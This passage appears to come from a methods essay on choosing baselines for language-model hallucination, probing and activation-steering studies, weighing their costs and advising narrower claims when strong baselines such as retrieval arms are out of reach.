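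Many baselines take less work than developing the method itself. For 1,000 questions, the four arms of the two-by-two design need 4,000 answers. A pool of 16 samples per question adds 16,000 and provides the voting baseline at every budget. The total of 20,000 is less than the 30,000 answers in the steering search described above. The pool can also be reused for every method tested on the same model and questions. Mirzaei generated all of the data for 36 comparisons on one machine without a graphics processor. A text-only classifier can reuse answers that the team has already labelled, and a verified-passage run needs no search engine.

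Some baselines take a lot of work and money, because researchers have to build a strong search system, pay for independent human labels, and retune every arm for each new model. For exploratory studies, the better solution is to make a narrower claim.

A held-out test and a check for leaks between training and test data are enough to show that a probe predicts certain labels on one dataset. The paper needs a text-only control only if it also claims that the activations hold information the text lacks. A paper about whether a direction influences answers needs to compare it with random vectors of the same size, but not with retrieval or voting. If the claim is that steering brings out unused knowledge, comparisons with other closed-book methods, such as a better prompt, are enough. A negative result, such as the correction rate of zero that Roy and colleagues reported, needs a check that the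 intervention can affect the output at all.

Running the simpler arms first can also save work. If a few solved examples in the prompt give the same gain as steering, the team learns this in an afternoon and can decide whether the more demanding arms are still worth running. The team can also use a small pilot to estimate how many answers change between arms, which determines how large the real test must be.

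The objection fails for papers that claim to reduce hallucination in systems people use. Those papers need a retrieval arm, whatever resources it takes. A team without the resources for one can still publish the closed-book result, provided the title and abstract limit the claim to the closed-book setting.
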